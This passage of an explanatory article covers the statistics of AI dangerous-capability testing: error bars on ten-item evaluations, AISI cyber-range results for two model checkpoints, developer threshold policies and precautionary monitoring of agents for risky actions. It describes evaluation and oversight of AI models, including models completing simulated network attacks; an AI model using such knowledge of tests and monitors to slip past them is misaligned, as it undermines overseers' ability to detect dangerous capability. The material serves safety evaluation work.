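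Better tests can reduce these numbers more than longer tests can. If a test campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against dangerous models and 10 percent of the time against safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. But to measure the 90 percent figure, the tester needs a model known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report how often their methods succeed on such a model.

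### Averages and worst cases

In their ICML paper *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) examine when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Tests can support a claim about the average pass rate if the tester draws items at random from the family. The observed pass rate then approaches the true one as the number of trials grows, whatever the model's internal workings. The number of trials needed is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error the tester will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many trials.

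Covering several environments, such as different types of computer network, can take many more trials than covering one. In the worst case, m unrelated environments need about m times as many. If the environments overlap enough that a single set of items can represent them all, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of m.

Wu and colleagues prove that testing a model from the outside can fail for claims about every case in a family, even when the tester can choose each query based on earlier answers. The exceptions may lie in a small set of inputs that nobody tries. If a model refuses or fails on all but 100 of a million possible requests, a thousand random requests would reveal an exception less than 10 percent of the time. A large enough random sample can support a claim that a model passes fewer than 5 percent of tasks of some kind, because that claim is about an average. The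 claim that no prompt will ever bring out the capability is about the worst case, so it requires either evidence about how the model works or limits on what users can ask.

Dangerous-capability items are rarely a random sample, so the 26 percent bound after ten failures applies only to similar items under the same set-up. It is consistent with Barnett and Thiergart's claim that tests cannot put an upper bound on what a model could do with better tools or more effort.

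### Error bars on ten results

Evaluators commonly calculate a 95 percent interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, using the formula

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the share passed. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred results. When a model passes nothing, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the tester had become certain.

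In a simulation of 80,000 small evaluations with known true pass rates, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, normal intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have. So did bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly redrawing the observed results. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior worked well, as did the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at each candidate pass rate instead of at the observed one. Intervals missed the true rate more often when questions were grouped, as when several concern the same text. With few groups, even a normal interval corrected for grouping failed.

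| Passes in ten | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage at every true pass rate. Its upper limit after zero passes is 31 percent rather than 26 because it allows for errors on both sides. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because the exact one is usually wider than necessary.

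That preference makes sense for comparing ordinary benchmark scores, but less so for claims of absence. After zero passes in ten items, the one-sided 95 percent Wilson upper bound is 21 percent. A model with a true rate of 22 percent would fail all ten items in 8 percent of tests, so the bound would wrongly exclude the true rate more often than the nominal 5 percent. The exact bound keeps this error rate at or below 5 percent, which justifies its extra width where missing a capability is the worse mistake.

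### Two checkpoints on one cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network simulation, called The Last Ones, gives a real example. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and 22 steps on average. The institute then received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development), which finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

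The success rate doubled, but the exact intervals, 7 to 65 percent and 26 to 88 percent, overlap widely. Comparing the two rates directly is more reliable than checking whether their intervals overlap. Under Fisher's exact test, if both checkpoints were equally able and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would occur 37 percent of the time. On the logit scale, the gap is 1.25 with a standard error of 0.94. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

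A rule that flags five or more successes would clear the first checkpoint and flag the second. If two equally able models each had a 45 percent chance of finishing the range on each attempt, half the time the rule would flag one and clear the other.

The newer checkpoint may well still be more capable. It finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, a gap that large would arise by chance 21 percent of the time, so the result supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. AISI cautions against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. It now reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, one more than Digital Watch had reported, which changes the conclusions very little.

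This uncertainty doesn't matter if the threshold is whether a model can complete such an attack at all. Three successes are enough to show that it can, and AISI did conclude that the earlier checkpoint could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. But if the threshold is a 50 percent success rate, ten attempts are too few to show whether either checkpoint is above or below it. The intervals also apply to this one range, which has no active defenders, and not to company networks in general.

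### How developers combine scores and judgement

OpenAI defines its published threshold for critical cyber capability by what a model can do, not by a test score. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Neither condition includes a required number of systems or success rate, so experts have to decide what a set of scores implies. An internal advisory group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

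Google DeepMind gives scores a more formal role by mapping each threshold to a score. Shah and colleagues also recommend forecasting when models will reach a threshold, so that protections are ready in time. For models with a dangerous capability, they test the protections with a team given extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in more effort than the testers. These advantages act as a safety margin, though nobody has expressed it in logits or error rates.

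Anthropic's DNA screening test has an explicit cutoff of ten passes in ten. A model with one attempt at each pathogen and a 90 percent chance of success on each would miss that cutoff 65 percent of the time. This strict rule makes false alarms very unlikely but is a poor safeguard on its own, which may be one reason Anthropic also relies on exercises with human experts.

Expert judgement helps most when it is independent of the scores. Suppose a test and a panel of experts would each miss a dangerous model 17 percent of the time, and the developer flags the model if either result is concerning. If their errors are independent, both miss it about 3 percent of the time. If the experts mainly interpret the test results, the combined miss rate stays close to 17 percent. Developers don't publish figures that would show which case is closer to what happens in practice.

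The closer a low score is to the threshold, the weaker the argument that the system lacks a dangerous capability. AISI makes this point in its template for such arguments. Confidence can fall quickly on a ten-item test, where the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the pass rate rises from 26 percent after no passes to 61 percent after three.

*Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes how Duvenaud's team at Anthropic tried to combine thresholds for separate skills, such as hacking, planning and deceiving people, but gave up because it couldn't defend the combinations. The team then estimated how often a model succeeded in small simulated interactions, extrapolated to the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and worked backwards to a threshold. The simulations included oversight, so the test measured the model together with its safeguards.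 This method can require extremely low success rates. For example, keeping the chance of even one success in 100,000 independent interactions below 1 percent requires a success rate below about one in ten million, and demonstrating that would take about 30 million failed trials in a row.

One recent proposal avoids small batteries. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can measure perplexity on huge amounts of text, so random error would be negligible. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks, and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without improving its perplexity. The proposal would replace the error from having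 few items with uncertainty about how perplexity relates to any particular danger.

### Precautionary designation

A developer can also treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI did this with Astra in early August 2026, when it began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it was used as an agent, including in training and testing. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after further evaluations, the company had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. The protections were therefore in place more than three weeks before that conclusion, when a miss could have done harm inside the company's own systems.

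Precaution makes particular sense because many of the errors in these tests understate ability. Incomplete elicitation, a prior centred on weaker models, and a battery whose hardest items are too easy all have this effect. A developer often can't correct for these errors because it can't measure how large they are, but a precautionary designation protects against all of them.

But precaution has drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its stricter requirements slow releases, and that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Delays and restrictions also keep useful tools from people who would do no harm with them, including network defenders.

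Flagging models more often also makes each warning less informative. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and passes 60 percent of items, while the others pass 20 percent. If the developer flags every model that passes at least four items, 46 percent of the flagged models are dangerous. If it lowers the threshold to two, it misses almost no dangerous models, but only 15 percent of those flagged are dangerous. Gekker and colleagues warn that people may have lost trust in overly strict tests by the time a real risk appears.

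Developers can limit this damage by publishing the estimate and the precaution separately. OpenAI did this to some extent when it wrote "cannot rule out" in August and "meets" in September, which let outsiders see how strong the evidence was. Stating which results would lift a precautionary designation, and when the developer will next review it, would also help. Otherwise a developer has little reason to gather more evidence once the protections are in place, and outsiders never learn how often its warnings were false alarms. The Astra case can't establish that rate, because it is a single case and the later evidence confirmed the warning.
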